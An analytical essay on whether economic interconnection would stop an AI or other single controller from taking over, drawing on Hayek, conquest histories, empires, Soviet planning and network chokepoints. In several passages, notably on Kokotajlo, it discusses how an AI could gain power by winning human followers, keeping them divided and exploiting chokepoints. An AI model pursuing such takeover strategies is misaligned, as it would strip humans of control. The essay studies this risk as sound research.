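Brynjolfsson and Hitzig turn the dispute into a mathematical model of who should own a business's assets. The business has a headquarters and several local managers, who might each run a café. Everyone chooses how much effort to put into work such as learning what the neighbours like to eat. They then share the proceeds according to the Shapley value, a rule that gives each party what it adds to the business, averaged over all the orders in which the parties could have joined. A manager who owns her café could keep running it if she fell out with headquarters, so she can expect a larger share of what her effort brings in, and she works harder.

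In this model, local ownership is always better if only the manager can hold the local knowledge. If headquarters owns two cafés but only one manager cooperates, the other café is useless because nobody else knows how to run it. Owning both therefore gives headquarters no extra reason to invest, and it gives the managers less reason to work hard. This is a mathematical version of Hayek's argument.

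The result changes if AI makes the knowledge transferable. Let N be the number of managers, each with one asset, and K the number of assets that headquarters can process. The coordination gain, λ, is the factor by which joint direction multiplies the value of extra effort, so it is 1 if coordination adds nothing. Local autonomy, α, is the share of the value of a manager's effort, from 0 to 1, that she could still produce without headquarters.

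With central ownership, the K assets that headquarters can process each get the multiplier λ. With local ownership, all N managers keep the ordinary value of working with headquarters, plus a bonus for being able to go it alone. If the managers are alike, central ownership is sure to produce more in total when

K × λ > N × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)],

or, after dividing both sides by K, when

λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)].

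The fraction (N + 1)/(N − 1) comes from the rule for sharing the proceeds and is close to 1 when there are many managers.

In a chain of 100 cafés whose managers could each produce 20% of that value alone, N = 100 and α = 0.2, so the expression in square brackets is about 1.2. If headquarters can process only 10 cafés, λ has to exceed about 12, meaning that coordination has to make effort about twelve times as valuable. If headquarters can process all 100, λ only has to exceed about 1.2. If coordination doubles the value of effort, the chain meets the condition once headquarters can process 61 cafés. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership may also be better below these thresholds, for instance if headquarters' own investment is especially valuable.

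In this model, interdependence favours headquarters, because headquarters can take account of how decisions at one café affect the other 99, while a manager who sees only her own café can't. If the cafés had nothing to gain from coordination, λ would be 1 and the condition could never hold. The more they depend on one another, the higher λ is and the lower α tends to be, and both changes favour headquarters. So once knowledge can move, the first premise of the sceptical argument becomes a reason to expect more central control.

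The model probably makes this look easier than it is, because it treats K as fixed and independent of λ. Shalizi's estimate suggests that connections also make the processing harder. If computing time grows as n³·⁵, a headquarters that goes from processing 10 connected assets to 100 needs about 3,200 times as much computing. Interdependence therefore increases both what the centre can gain and how much it has to calculate, and the model doesn't show which grows faster in a real economy.

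The model also leaves out conflict. The parties choose together who will own the assets, and nobody who loses a café damages its equipment in response. The model can show when central ownership would produce more, but managers would behave very differently if a system seized their cafés by force.

### Cookies, supermarkets and the limits of the centre

The evidence from business is consistent with the model. In the 1980s, the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder, Debbi Fields, said a manager's job was to carry out the plan, not to make one. Walmart linked its shops to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and its central managers came to decide what each shop stocked and how much of it.

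Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also report that the four largest American retailers' market share has risen from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40% today. Across the private sector, the four largest firms' share has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Firms that invest heavily in information technology tend to grow larger, mostly in sales rather than staff.

Most of this happened before modern AI, and firms also grow for other reasons, such as buying their competitors. Four retailers with 40% of the market are also far from one retailer with all of it. More importantly, Walmart plans inside a market, where it can see what other shops charge for towels and what its suppliers could earn elsewhere. If Walmart owned every shop, factory and cotton field in the world, it would lose those prices and face the problem that Mises described. Successful planning within firms is therefore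 weak evidence that one firm could plan everything.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss several forces that could work against centralisation, including the possibility that people remain better at some tasks, especially rare cases about which there is little data. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Acemoglu thinks current models can't make non-obvious connections across domains, which a planner of connected assets would have to do. But Brynjolfsson and Hitzig are writing about AI that can do all the mental work people do, and they expect human advantages to shrink as AI improves.

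Distance and the need for speed could also keep decisions local. A machine on Mars can't wait many minutes for instructions from Earth before avoiding a rock, and a trading program may need to act within a fraction of a second. But local decisions don't necessarily disperse control, since the machine on Mars may still be working toward goals set on Earth.

Laws could do more to keep control dispersed. Governments can block mergers, restrict the pooling of personal data and insist that human judges pass sentences. These rules would hinder a company that obeyed the law, but they would be less reliable against a system that could influence the people who wrote or enforced them.

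Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also note that if AI can give headquarters the café manager's knowledge, it can also give her some of what headquarters knows about suppliers and prices, which makes it easier for her to manage alone. They still expect the centre to have the advantage where interdependence is strong. But the same technology could help people under an unwelcome controller organise without that controller.

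### Whether the knowledge stays with its owners

The journalist Timothy Lee uses Hayek directly against the idea of a singleton. In *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, written for Understanding AI in late 2023, he argues that knowledge, unlike computing power, is useful only for particular tasks. Knowing a great deal about French literature doesn't help an AI design a rocket. Much of the knowledge that does help is held in rocket companies' private databases and by their employees, so he expects those companies to have the best AI for designing rockets, and chip companies the best AI for designing chips. He also thinks arms manufacturers are unlikely to share what they know with a rogue AI trying to build a robot army. He concludes that power will stay spread out even if AI becomes better than people at almost every mental task.

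One system can know about both rockets and Flaubert, even if knowledge of rockets is useless for reading Flaubert. People specialise partly because nobody lives long enough to learn everything, and an AI that has learned two subjects doesn't have to forget one to use the other. Lee's argument is stronger when it relies on owners keeping their secrets. Secrecy depends on passwords, contracts and loyalty, and it fails if companies give the secrets away for convenience. If a rocket company and a chip company both used copies of the same AI model, each copy would learn its company's business. How well the companies kept the copies apart would determine whether the copies could combine what they had learned.

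Acemoglu has a similar worry. He points out that a few very large corporations lead AI development, that their business is centralising information, and that a large share of humanity might come to get its information from the same model. He still wants decentralisation, but he no longer trusts markets to provide it and thinks governments may have to regulate them. People have often cited Hayek to argue the opposite, that governments should regulate less.

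### From inefficiency to power

Even if all these obstacles held, they would show only that a central controller would run the economy badly, not that it would lose power. Acemoglu makes this point with the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. In his view, Stalin had enough information and used it to take as much grain from the region as he could, so the famine was not a failure to calculate the right allocation.

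Taking grain requires much less knowledge than growing it well. Officials who seize grain have to find the barns, but they don't have to know which corner of a field drains badly. One reader of the Cosmos Institute essay commented that perfect planning may be impossible, but there is plenty of room to make existing planning ten times better. A state with good cameras and language models might become much better at finding hidden grain even if it ran farms no better than before.

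How much inefficiency Mises's argument implies a controller could survive depends partly on how strongly one reads it. In the 1935 essay reprinted as Mises Daily's *Socialist Calculation*, Hayek explains that Mises sometimes loosely called socialism "impossible" when he meant that it made rational calculation impossible. The economist Joseph Salerno disagrees, insisting in *Why a Socialist Economy is "Impossible"* that Mises meant the word literally. In *Economic Calculation under Socialism*, Mises (1922) allowed that rational action might survive in "small and insignificant things", but thought it would mostly be impossible in production.

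The sociologist Max Weber, who reached similar conclusions at about the same time, warned that the waste might be great enough to prevent densely populated countries from feeding everyone. If that is right, a controller that abolished markets could destroy the industries it depended on. The Soviet Union lasted for decades under central planning, so waste on this scale is evidently not always fatal to a government, at least while it can look at market prices in other countries.

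Waste is more dangerous for a controller that has rivals. Suppose two blocs start with economies of the same size, and one grows by 1% a year because its ruler plans everything, while the other grows by 3%. After fifty years, the second economy is about 2.7 times as large and can afford many more soldiers and computers. A controller that already ruled the whole world would face no faster-growing economy, so it could tolerate inefficiency that would have ruined it while it still had rivals.

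A controller might avoid inefficiency altogether by letting people trade as they liked, taxing them, and intervening only when somebody threatened its position. That would be close to Bostrom's light-handed singleton, and the controller would benefit from the dispersed knowledge that Hayek admired. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe milder ways to turn economic strength into political power, such as lobbying and controlling the AI systems through which people get their news, neither of which requires planning production.

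But a free economy also lets the controller's opponents get rich and gain knowledge the controller lacks. A company that can hire engineers and buy computers to design better refrigerators can use the same people and machines to build a rival AI, and inspectors who know little about refrigerators might not notice.

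## Historical cases: conquests, empires and planned economies

For thousands of years, rulers have governed people who knew a great deal that the rulers did not. One clear case is enough to refute the claim that nobody can control a society without understanding it, and cases can also suggest how rulers managed it. Historical cases are much weaker evidence of how often such attempts succeed, because there are few of them and people remember successful conquerors such as Cortés better than those who failed. Every ruler so far has been human, so the cases don't show what a machine could do that a human couldn't.

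### Small forces and large empires

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo used three conquests of the early sixteenth century to argue that an AI might take over the world without an overwhelming technological advantage.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, intending to conquer an empire of several million people. He took the Aztec emperor hostage and for a while ruled the capital, Tenochtitlan, through him. When a Spanish force twice the size of his own came to arrest him, he defeated it and recruited the survivors. An uprising then drove him out of the city with heavy losses, but he returned in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and somewhere between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, and won.

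Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a time of plague and civil war. He approached the emperor, Atahualpa, with promises of peace, captured him in an ambush, and gave orders through him for the following months. Afonso de Albuquerque had an easier goal, which was to seize ports around the Indian Ocean so that Portugal could control the trade. He usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers. His opponents were better armed than the Inca, and some had more cannons than he did. Afonso attacked Aden in 1513 and failed to take it, which left the Red Sea open to rival merchants, so Kokotajlo is too generous in considering the plan complete by that year.

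In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes conquest as mostly a matter of getting people to obey, in which each victory brings allies for the next battle. On this view, an attacker doesn't need to be stronger than all its opponents combined, because it never has to fight them all at once. The conquistadors had better ships and armour, but Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would have conquered Mexico. He guesses that the Europeans also had more practice at arriving in unfamiliar places and playing local factions against one another.

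Kokotajlo admits that he is no historian and found Afonso on the morning he wrote the post, while looking for a third example. He had predicted that such an example would exist, which counts slightly in favour of his idea, but he was looking for successes. When somebody asked him about failures, he guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas and starved. Other expeditions and colonies failed in different ways. Pedro de Alvarado, a veteran of the conquest of Mexico, led an expedition towards Quito in 1534, lost many of his people in the snow of the Andes, and sold his ships and equipment to Pizarro's partner. The Welsers, a German banking family, held Venezuela for less than two decades before their colony collapsed.

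### Whose war it was

In *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, a review of eight recent books, Dyck (2024) raises the more basic objection that it is misleading to ask how a small group of Spaniards defeated huge armies. In one of these books, Stefan Rinke treats the fall of Tenochtitlan as the last stage of a larger war among the peoples of the region. The Tlaxcalans and others used the Spaniards to bring down an empire they hated. Restall writes in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* that local people saw a civil war in which the Spaniards had an important but secondary part.

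By Kokotajlo's own figures, Spaniards made up at most about 1% of the army that took the city, so the imbalance was far smaller than 500 against several million. This weakens the comparison with a lone AI defeating humanity, but it supports his point about diplomacy, since the Spaniards ended up in charge after a war that other people mostly fought. They then broke their treaties with their allies.

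Readers of Kokotajlo's post also objected that the conquerors succeeded mainly because of disease. He replied that smallpox arrived after Cortés had fled the capital, that it killed Cortés's allies too, and that Cortés still had to fight a very large army to get back in. Kokotajlo allows that disease may have caused chaos that the Spaniards could exploit. Disease played no part in Afonso's success.

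The historians also disagree on some points. R. Alan Covey, in another of the books Dyck reviews, plays down disease and technology, and describes Incas who captured horses and forced Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder. But ICT, an Indigenous news outlet, reported that Restall blamed the Aztecs' defeat on disease, local rivalries and Spanish steel. The American cases are therefore better evidence about societies already in turmoil than about stable ones. Afonso had no plague or civil war to help him, but he too relied on local conflicts, and he didn't try to rule whole empires.

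### What the conquerors knew

Cortés set out knowing little beyond rumours of a rich empire. He learned more on the way from people such as Malintzin, an enslaved woman who translated for him, and from allies who knew which cities resented the Aztecs. Neither side knew what caused smallpox or how to stop it.

The Spaniards also understood little of the societies they had conquered. A participant in the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk points out that the conquerors didn't speak the local languages at first, so they left local elites in place and took over the existing systems of tribute and forced labour.

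Centralised empires made this easier. Tribute already flowed into the capital and orders flowed out, so whoever held the capital could use both. Peoples without a single capital often resisted for much longer. The Spaniards had to fight the Maya one city or kingdom at a time, and the last independent Maya kingdom fell only in 1697. The Mapuche of southern Chile stayed independent until the 1880s. The links that held the Aztec and Inca empires together therefore seem to have helped their conquerors, whereas looser societies had less central organisation for an invader to take over.

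Taking the capital was also much quicker than securing the country. Pizarro captured Atahualpa within months of arriving, but by Kokotajlo's account the Spaniards took until 1572 to complete their dominance of the region, fighting several rebellions and one another. Restall calls the idea that such conquests were completed a myth, because conquest was still going on at the end of the sixteenth century.

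### Ruling India through Indians

The East India Company, a London trading firm, used similar methods for longer. At Plassey in 1757, its officer Robert Clive had about 3,000 men, most of them Indian, against perhaps 50,000 under the ruler of Bengal. But Clive had already made a deal with Mir Jafar, one of the ruler's commanders, whose troops stood by during the battle. The Company put Mir Jafar on the throne, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect Bengal's taxes.

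The East India Company knew little about who farmed which field in Bengal or how much each farmer could pay. In 1793, under the Permanent Settlement, it fixed the sum that each landholder, or zamindar, owed every year and left him to collect it from the farmers. If he didn't pay, the Company auctioned his land. To enforce this, officials in Calcutta only needed to know whether each estate's yearly payment had arrived.

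This simple arrangement had drawbacks for the Company, which had promised never to raise the sums and so gained nothing when land became more valuable. The Company also had little influence over how zamindars treated the farmers, though the farmers might blame it for their treatment.

After 1858, the British government ruled India itself, in the period known as the Raj, but it still relied heavily on Indians. Around 1900, the Indian Civil Service, the elite corps at the top of the administration, had about 1,000 members in a country of almost 300 million people. Indian princes governed about two-fifths of the territory. This was indirect rule in the strict sense, because the princes kept their own courts, taxes and police, while Britain controlled their foreign relations and could remove them. In the rest of India, hundreds of thousands of Indian clerks, policemen and village headmen carried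 out the orders of British officials.

Britain insisted on certain outcomes, including regular taxes, open trade routes and no rival armies. It left most other matters to people who understood them and could tolerate arrangements that varied greatly between villages. In Ashby's terms, it needed few responses because it accepted many states of the system.

### The rebellion of 1857

The Company ruled partly through Indian soldiers, who by 1857 outnumbered the British soldiers in its armies by at least five to one. That year, a rumour spread that the cartridges for a new rifle were greased with cow and pig fat, which would have defiled Hindus and Muslims. In May, soldiers at Meerut rebelled, marched to Delhi and declared the elderly Mughal emperor their leader. Most regiments of the Bengal Army either joined the revolt or were disarmed by British commanders who feared they would.

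Many British officers vouched for their own regiments until the day those regiments rebelled. The officers relied on the soldiers themselves for news about the regiments, so their information was unreliable when they most needed it.

The revolt was especially widespread in Awadh, a kingdom that the Company had annexed the year before. Officials there had started taking villages from the great landlords to deal with the farmers directly. Many of the landlords rebelled, and many farmers followed them, even though the policy was meant to help the farmers. The Company therefore faced some of its worst resistance soon after it had tried to manage local affairs more closely.

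The British took more than a year to defeat the rebellion, and succeeded largely because their intermediaries did not act together. The Company's other two armies, in Madras and Bombay, mostly stayed loyal. Sikh and Gurkha troops helped retake Delhi and Lucknow, and most princes either helped the British or kept out of the fighting.

After the 1857 rebellion, Britain stopped annexing the princes' states and promised to respect their rights. It also raised the proportion of British soldiers and kept most of the artillery in British hands. Britain accepted less control over how India worked in return for a more secure hold on its government, and it ruled for almost another ninety years.

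Kokotajlo imagines a takeover in which AI advisers become the real rulers and use the humans who obey them to suppress those who don't. Like the Company, the advisers would rely on human followers who supplied local knowledge and labour but could turn against them. The advisers would need to keep these followers divided or replace them.

### Planning an economy by hand

Soviet planners tried to do much of what the British in India had avoided. From the late 1920s, the state planning agency, Gosplan, aimed to direct production across the whole country, mainly with a method called material balances. For each important product, officials listed where supplies would come from (factories, stocks and imports) and where they would go (other factories, building sites, households, exports and reserves). If the uses exceeded the supplies, officials raised a production target, cut someone's allocation,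 or told factories to use less material per unit.

Each correction upset other balances. Suppose, with invented numbers, that making a tonne of steel takes 0.8 tonnes of coal, and that mining a tonne of coal uses 0.05 tonnes of steel. A plan for 100 extra tonnes of steel requires 80 tonnes of coal, which require 4 more tonnes of steel, which require another 3.2 tonnes of coal, and so on. The totals settle at about 104 tonnes of steel and 83 of coal. This is easy to calculate for two products, but planners had thousands and worked largely on paper, so they could follow such chains for only a few steps. They often closed the remaining gaps by demanding that factories become more efficient.

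Soviet planners also planned far fewer products than the country made. In the last decades of the Soviet Union, Gosplan drew up balances for only about 2,000 products, while the state supply agency and the ministries handled tens of thousands of other categories. Shalizi put the number of distinct products in the country at about 12 million. If Gosplan's balances had covered all of them, each balance would have combined an average of 6,000 products.

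Factory managers usually decided what the plan left out, and their bonuses depended on meeting its targets. If the plan measured output in tonnes, managers had a reason to make heavy goods. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained that factories were making the heaviest chandeliers possible for this reason. Managers also hid spare capacity, because planners tended to base next year's target on this year's output. They hoarded materials and employed fixers (*tolkachi*) to obtain supplies that had been allocated under the plan but had not arrived.

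Some officials invented output. In the cotton scandal that came to light in Uzbekistan in the 1980s, investigators found that Moscow had paid over several years for millions of tonnes of cotton that nobody had grown. Cotton is much easier to check than an engineer's skill, but the people who weighed, recorded and transported it could all benefit from the false figures.

Central direction worked better for a few priorities. The Soviet Union built enormous numbers of tanks and put the first person into space, partly because planners could send the best materials and engineers to those projects and let consumers go without. Failures such as a tank that didn't move were also hard to hide. So a controller can direct some things in detail if it is willing to neglect many others and can check whether it got what it ordered.

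### Networks for planners

In 1962, the computer scientist Victor Glushkov proposed a national network to manage the Soviet economy. Cosmos Institute recounts that the plan worried Washington enough for the CIA to create a special task force. But Soviet leaders balked at the cost, equivalent to more than a trillion dollars today, and the network never went beyond a proposal. It would have sped up reporting and calculation, but by itself it would have done little about false figures, since officials could have sent invented cotton harvest figures to a computer in Moscow as easily as real ones.

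Chile's socialist government began a more modest project, Cybersyn, in 1971. Its designer was Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who drew heavily on Ashby's work. The system connected state-owned factories to Santiago by telex, and software checked their daily figures for unusual changes. A factory had time to solve a problem itself before the system reported it to a higher level, so the design relied on delegation instead of a central plan for everything.

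During a strike by lorry owners in October 1972, the government used the telex links to find out where goods were short and which lorries it could still use. This was useful in an emergency, but much easier than planning an economy. The army overthrew the government in September 1973, before the system was finished, so no one knows how well it would have worked.

### Ruling a society and running it

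Soviet planning lasted for decades despite its faults, and the Communist Party held power for about seventy years. The party kept control by approving appointments to important posts throughout the country, including the directors of large factories. It also banned rival parties, censored the press and employed a vast secret police. Everyone involved knew that a party secretary could dismiss a factory's director even with no idea whether the factory could make more tractors.

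This way of ruling still takes knowledge, but of a narrower kind. The party had to learn who was loyal and who was holding meetings before a group became dangerous, and it could often do this without knowing how much a tractor should cost.

The political scientist James Scott explains in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) how rulers make such knowledge easier to obtain. A village may have its own units of measurement, overlapping rights to land, and people known by nicknames that mean nothing to outsiders, so a tax collector needs a local guide. States therefore introduced permanent surnames, standard measures and maps that assign each plot to one owner. Scott calls the result "legibility". The state changes the society until a distant official can read it, though the records omit much of what local people know.

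His best-known example is German forestry. From the late eighteenth century, foresters replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species, usually Norway spruce, that they could count and harvest easily. The first generation of trees grew very well, but later ones often did badly, partly because the foresters had removed the plants, insects and fungi that kept the soil healthy.

Scott makes a similar argument about Soviet collective farms. He considers them mostly a failure at growing food but a success at taking grain from the countryside and controlling the people in it. Instead of having to find the crops of millions of separate households, officials could collect from a much smaller number of large farms whose chairmen depended on the state.

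The cases therefore support a distinction between ruling a society and running it. Ruling requires a controller to decide who holds power, take the resources it wants and stop anyone from reversing those decisions, while running a society requires making its farms, factories and schools work well. The Spaniards, the British and the Soviet Communist Party all ruled large societies that they didn't understand in detail. Of the three, the party tried hardest to run its society, and it ran it badly. These cases are strong evidence against the second premise of the interconnection claim, at least within one country or empire.

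A ruler lives on what the society produces, so economic failure eventually threatens political control. By the 1980s, the Soviet economy was stagnating, and Mikhail Gorbachev loosened censorship and allowed contested elections, partly in the hope of reviving it. The republics then began to break away. *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* (Taagepera, 1997) notes that the country's divisions became obvious once the government relaxed its restraints and people dared to speak. Historians still argue about whether the country could have survived without those reforms. On either view, economic failure took decades to endanger the party's rule, and the party had richer rivals during that time.

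### How large empires grew

None of these rulers came close to governing the whole planet. Taagepera, an Estonian political scientist, used historical atlases to trace the areas of large states over 5,000 years. Measured against the world's dry land outside Antarctica, some of the largest were:

| Empire | Approximate date of greatest size | Area (million km²) | Share of dry land |
|---|---|---:|---:|
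| Achaemenid Persia | 500 BC | 5.5 | 4% |
| Islamic Caliphate | AD 720–750 | 11.1 | 8% |
| Mongol | 1309 | 24.0 | 18% |
| Russian | 1895 | 22.8 | 17% |
| British | 1920 | 35.5 | 27% |

These areas reflect what empires claimed more than what they controlled. Taagepera effectively measures the area a state would cover in an atlas, and much of the British Empire's area was Canadian tundra and Australian desert. Book and Sword's *Be Careful with Rein Taagepera’s Lists of Largest Empires* also points out that the lists rely on research from the 1970s and earlier, and that later researchers added eight empires Taagepera had missed.

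To describe how concentrated power over land has been, Taagepera calculates an "effective number" of states,

N = A² / ΣAᵢ²

where A is the total area and Aᵢ is the area of each state. Two equal states that share all the land give N = 2. One state with half the land and a great many tiny ones give N of about 4. By his rough estimate, N was close to a million 5,000 years ago. It fell to 9 when the British empire was at its largest, and by 1995 it was back up to 24.

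Extending the long trend gives a single world state in about 3800, but Taagepera warns against treating this as a forecast. He attributes the trend to technology for coordinating more people over longer distances, but he had no quantitative model of this effect. Past record-holders also grew partly by claiming sparsely populated land, and almost none is left. Any further record, he writes, "will have to come from someone else's hide". In *How Top States Have Become Larger*, Taagepera and Nemčok (2024) consider a world state highly unlikely much before the year 3000 if the past is any guide.

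The past may be a poor guide if somebody invents a new way to govern. The researcher Raoul Naroll estimated an even chance of a world state by about 2200. He assumed in 1967 that there would always be at least one state as large as the Soviet Union, but the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

### How long they lasted

Taagepera measures a state's duration as the time it keeps more than half of its greatest stable area. Among 78 major states whose durations were complete, the median was 130 years, with no tendency to rise or fall over 5,000 years. *Growth–Decline Patterns and Durations of Empires*, another chapter of Taagepera and Nemčok's 2024 book, gives about 180 years for the very largest empires and 100 when it includes lesser but still major states.

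States that grew slowly tended to last longer. Taagepera's average relationship is roughly D = 25√R, where R is the number of years a state took to grow from 20% to 80% of its greatest area and D is how many years it lasted. A state that took 25 years to grow would last about 125 years, and one that took a century would last about 250. But the correlation is weak, so the formula is of little use for predicting how long a particular empire would last.

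Researchers disagree about whether empires become fragile with age. *The Life-Spans of Empires* (Arbesman, 2011) found that an old empire was no more likely to collapse in a given year than a young one. If that is right, a median lifespan of 130 years means that about 77% of empires last at least fifty years, but only about 7% last five hundred. A later study of 324 premodern states by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, described in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, found that their risk of ending rose steeply over the first two centuries. The risk then levelled off at a high rate, according to Resilience's account of the study.

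Rule that lasts for decades is therefore not unusual among states that grew large enough to enter these lists. But Taagepera's figures track territory, regardless of who governs it. He counts China as one continuous state from the Manchu conquest to the present, although a revolution ended the dynasty in 1912 and the Communists took power in 1949. Such changes would matter greatly to a controller that wanted its own goals to survive, so the durations overstate how long one agent with one set of goals kept control.

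### Why none became global

Governors were harder to control in larger empires. A ruler had to give distant governors enough power to deal with trouble, and they could use it to become independent. According to Taagepera, the Persians were among the first to manage this well, from about 550 BC, partly by sending messages through relay stations. China later divided provincial authority among three officials who watched one another, and other rulers moved governors around before they could build up a following. All these methods took people and attention. In their 2024 book, Taagepera and Nemčok describe how the share of people who coordinate grows as an empire matures, while the share who produce shrinks.

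Expansion also brought empires into contact with stronger neighbours and gave them longer borders to defend. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk, participants asked why each conquest doesn't make the next one easier until one empire controls everything. Kokotajlo answered that new territory usually brings more soldiers and money, but that distance, language and weakening unity make each addition harder to hold. The Mongol empire, which grew faster than any before it, also broke apart over succession, a problem a machine might avoid.

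Faster communication has removed only some of these limits. Taagepera and Nemčok link the growth of the largest empires to jumps in the speed of messages, and the telegraph let London send orders to Delhi within hours. But the British empire lost most of its territory in the half-century after its peak, when messages were faster than ever. The empire's opponents could also communicate faster. The Indian National Congress organised its campaigns across the subcontinent with the railways, newspapers and telegraph lines that had helped the British govern it.

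## Chokepoints and cascading failures in global infrastructure

The telegraph also gave Britain power over countries outside its empire. Before the First World War, Britain had a near-monopoly on the communications that international trade relied on, and it made extensive plans to use them to disrupt enemy economies. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) treats this as a precedent for how states now exploit global networks. The British cables were a chokepoint, meaning a node in a supply, finance or data network that many others depend on and cannot quickly replace.

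Britain could cut off German telegrams without understanding German industry. Chokepoints are a problem for the claim that an interconnected world stops anyone from gaining control of it, because interconnection creates them. But the power a chokepoint gives depends heavily on how soon its targets can find a substitute. Germany, for example, responded by trying to develop wireless.

### Who owns the world's companies

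If a few owners controlled most large companies, they might have power over the whole economy. To find out whether a few owners do, Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston traced every chain of shareholding that led to or from 43,060 transnational corporations in a 2007 database (*The network of global corporate control*, 2011). The resulting network had about 600,000 companies and shareholders, with just over a million ownership links.

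They then calculated how much revenue each shareholder could influence. In their main model, a shareholder who owns more than half of a company controls all of it, along with any company it controls. Suppose a fund owns 60% of a shipping line with revenue of $10 billion, and the shipping line owns 60% of a port operator with revenue of $5 billion. The fund's share of the combined revenue is $7.8 billion, but it controls all $15 billion. The calculation is harder when companies own shares in one another, because the same revenue can be counted many times. In an example with six firms worth one unit each, a simple calculation showed one firm controlling 54 units, so the researchers developed a correction.

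"The Network of Global Corporate Control" (2011) found that 737 shareholders held 80% of the control over transnational corporations' revenue. Nearly 40% was held by 147 corporations within a core of about 1,300 firms that mostly owned one another. Three-quarters of the core were banks, fund managers and other financial firms. Two other ways of estimating control gave similar results.

However, 147 corporations with different aims are not a single system. Vitali and colleagues wrote that no study had shown whether the group had ever acted as a bloc. Financial firms also don't always use the influence their shares give them. In research that Vitali and colleagues cite, funds run by Fidelity voted against management on governance proposals only 33% of the time, compared with an average of over 60% in 11 other cases. Owners who acted together could replace company directors, which would give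 them some power to direct the companies, but Vitali and colleagues measured only their opportunity to do so.

The figures also date from 2007, and index funds have grown enormously since then. Lehman Brothers ranked 34th in the world by control in that data. It went bankrupt in September 2008, so its influence over other companies' revenue evidently did not protect it from its own losses.

### Watching and cutting off

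Farrell and Newman study how governments have used control of network hubs as a source of power. In many networks, newcomers join wherever most others already are, because a payment system with ten thousand banks is far more useful than one with ten. Much of the traffic then passes through a few hubs, although nobody planned it. A government with authority over a hub can watch the traffic (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). Political scientists call this weaponized interdependence, defined by Drezner (2020) in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* as exploiting a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

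A government also needs laws and institutions that let it give orders to the hub's operators. According to Farrell and Newman, the United States could watch much of the world's internet traffic because so much of it passed through American companies, but it had no domestic institutions for cutting other countries off from the internet.

Two other political scientists, Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, expected such advantages to shrink over time, because dependence is usually mutual and rival hubs would develop. Farrell and Newman reply that the most important networks have become more centralised. Their main example is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment messages between banks. About 500 firms in 22 countries used it in 1977, compared with some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016.

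In 1992, an international body that fights money laundering asked SWIFT for access to its records, and SWIFT refused. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed them. SWIFT found the subpoena hard to resist, partly because it kept a copy of the records in Virginia. American investigators could then follow suspicious payments around the world. This partly answers Hayek, because SWIFT had already gathered in one place facts that had been scattered among thousands of banks.

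In March 2012, the European Union, under American pressure and worried about Iran's nuclear programme, banned SWIFT from serving listed Iranian banks. Iran's oil exports roughly halved between 2011 and 2013, although an oil embargo and other sanctions caused much of the fall. In 2015, Iran accepted limits on enriching uranium in return for sanctions relief that included access to SWIFT. Cutting off the banks had helped foreign governments gain some control over Iran's policy, but their demand was narrow, and inspectors could check compliance by counting centrifuges.

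The second attempt was less successful. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and SWIFT cut off important Iranian banks again, despite European opposition. European governments built their own payment channel, INSTEX, but it completed only one transaction before they closed it in 2023. Iran had more success selling to Chinese buyers, using tankers that hid where the oil came from. Its oil exports fell below half a million barrels a day by 2020 but recovered to around 1.5 million by 2024. In 2021, it also began enriching uranium to 60%, compared with the 3.67% the agreement had allowed. UN sanctions returned in September 2025.

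### Chips and rare earths

The United States and China each control things the other needs. In October 2022, Washington restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Nvidia, the leading designer of these chips, responded with weaker versions that complied, and Washington tightened the rules a year later. By then, the Chinese company Huawei had already released a phone with a fairly advanced processor made in China. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a highly capable model on about 2,000 of Nvidia's weaker chips and released it in December 2024.

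Making the best chips in large numbers was much harder. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only supplier of the most advanced chip-printing machines and has never had permission to sell them to China. The American controls therefore denied China much computing power but didn't stop it from building good AI models.

The controls also pushed China to do without American chips, which makes threatening to withhold them less effective. Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025) reports that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to essentially zero, and that Beijing had banned its biggest technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a more powerful chip, the H200, in return for a share of the revenue. But in August 2026, Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter still included no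 data-centre revenue from China.

China's own chokepoint worked faster. China has about 70% of the world's rare earth refining capacity, according to Exame's *China dá mais dois meses de trégua aos EUA* (2026). These metals go into electric cars, wind turbines and weapons. In April 2025, China began to require export licences for seven of them and for magnets that contain them, and the following month a magnet shortage stopped a Ford factory in Chicago for a week. In October, China announced much broader rules. Even a foreign company making goods outside China would have needed Chinese permission to export them if they contained more than 0.1% Chinese material, according to Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare*.

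Trump threatened a 100% tariff in response, but three weeks after the announcement he reached a truce with President Xi Jinping in South Korea. The United States cut its average tariff on Chinese goods from 57% to 47%. It also reportedly agreed to delay a rule extending its export controls to foreign subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, according to Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025). China suspended the October rules for a year, along with an earlier ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but kept the April licences.

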